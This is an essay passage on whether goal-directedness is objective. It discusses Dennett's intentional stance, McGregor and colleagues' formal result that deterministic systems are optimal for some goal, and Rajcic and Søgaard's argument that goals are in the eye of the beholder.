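Two observers may attribute different goals even to a system that does steer. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well, and both allow for some errors. They usually agree but occasionally conflict, perhaps about whether she will order steak or lobster, or even whether she will take her own life. Brown and Jones can each treat their own theory's failures as noise. If neither theory does better over the long run, Dennett thinks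 there may be no further fact about which one describes her real beliefs and desires. Both theories describe real patterns, and the observer chooses which to use.

A predictor that could simulate Ella exactly would not need either theory to know what she was going to do. It could also compare the theories in many more situations than she will ever face. One might prove better, or they might remain equally good.

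Dennett thinks that simple systems can be interpreted in more ways. We could describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be warmer, but with different sensors and controls the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If we give it eyes, ears, knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it becomes much harder to find another environment in which it would work, so in practice only one interpretation may make sense.

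In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not its internal workings. An interpretation of a system consists of an environment and a success event, which may occur at any step. A system is optimal if no other has a higher chance of achieving success at least once. They prove that, without further restrictions, many interpretations are usually available. They also prove that a system's behaviour is deterministic exactly when it is the only optimal system for some environment and success event.

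A simple construction shows why every deterministic system has such a goal. Suppose the environment sends inputs at random, so that every sequence of inputs is possible. At each step, success occurs with probability ½ if all outputs so far match what the system would have given in response to those inputs. After a single different output, success can no longer occur. The system itself is certain to succeed eventually, while any system that might behave differently has some chance of failing. By contrast, the success rate of a system that behaves randomly is an average of the success rates of various deterministic systems. At least one of those must do as well as the average, so the random system cannot be the only optimal one.

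This changes if the theory restricts which systems it compares. McGregor and colleagues use the example of an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver must go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but cannot tell the junctions apart or remember having passed one. Always turning and never turning both fail. A driver who turns with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at ¼ when p = ½. The only optimal driver without a memory is therefore one who tosses a fair coin at each junction.

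By the main theorem, even Rule 30 perfectly pursues a goal, such as producing the colours of its own centre column. But stating that goal requires stating the rule, so describing Rule 30 by its goal saves no bits. Neither does describing a stone by its supposed preference for its exact position. McGregor and colleagues regard the intentional stance as optional and question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. Their theorem supports this view only if a goal can be as long and artificial as we like. If we require a goal to be much shorter than the behaviour it predicts, and better than a rival description that mentions no goal, Stockfish and Rule 30 look very different.

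In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure they criticise, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, scores a system by how well one can predict it by assuming it pursues a given goal. For example, a mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze scores highly for the goal of reaching cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this goal is not precise enough. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. All these goals predict the same path through the maze. With two mice, one might move away from the cheese to mislead the other, and an observer would have to work out what each mouse expects the other to do.

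Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be found inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the same goal can be implemented in too many ways to be recognisable inside a system. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because a different program might have succeeded. The programs also received only the weights, and running the networks on examples from both tasks might have revealed the difference immediately.

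Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about precision is stronger, but it does not make every judgement about goals subjective. Once someone has stated a goal exactly and decided which situations count and how to score the predictions, it is a matter of fact whether that goal predicts the system better than a rival. The observer chooses which goals to compare. This is close to Dennett's view that people are free to take the intentional stance but not to decide how well it works. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend studying how systems behave in realistic simulations.

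A predictor with unlimited computing power could take that advice much further. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or just food, it could simulate the same mouse in a maze with cheese in one corner and bread in another. It could distinguish any two goals that would lead to different behaviour in some possible situation. Some goals, though, could not be distinguished by any test of behaviour. In the construction for deterministic systems, for example, changing the probability of success at each step from ½ to ⅓ gives a different environment in which the same system is still the only optimal one. To choose between such descriptions, the predictor would have to look inside the system. Stockfish's code compares scores when it chooses a move, which is a reason to prefer a description of its goal that matches those scores. Wolfram's ten-state machine contains nothing similar, so the observer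 would still have to choose the description.
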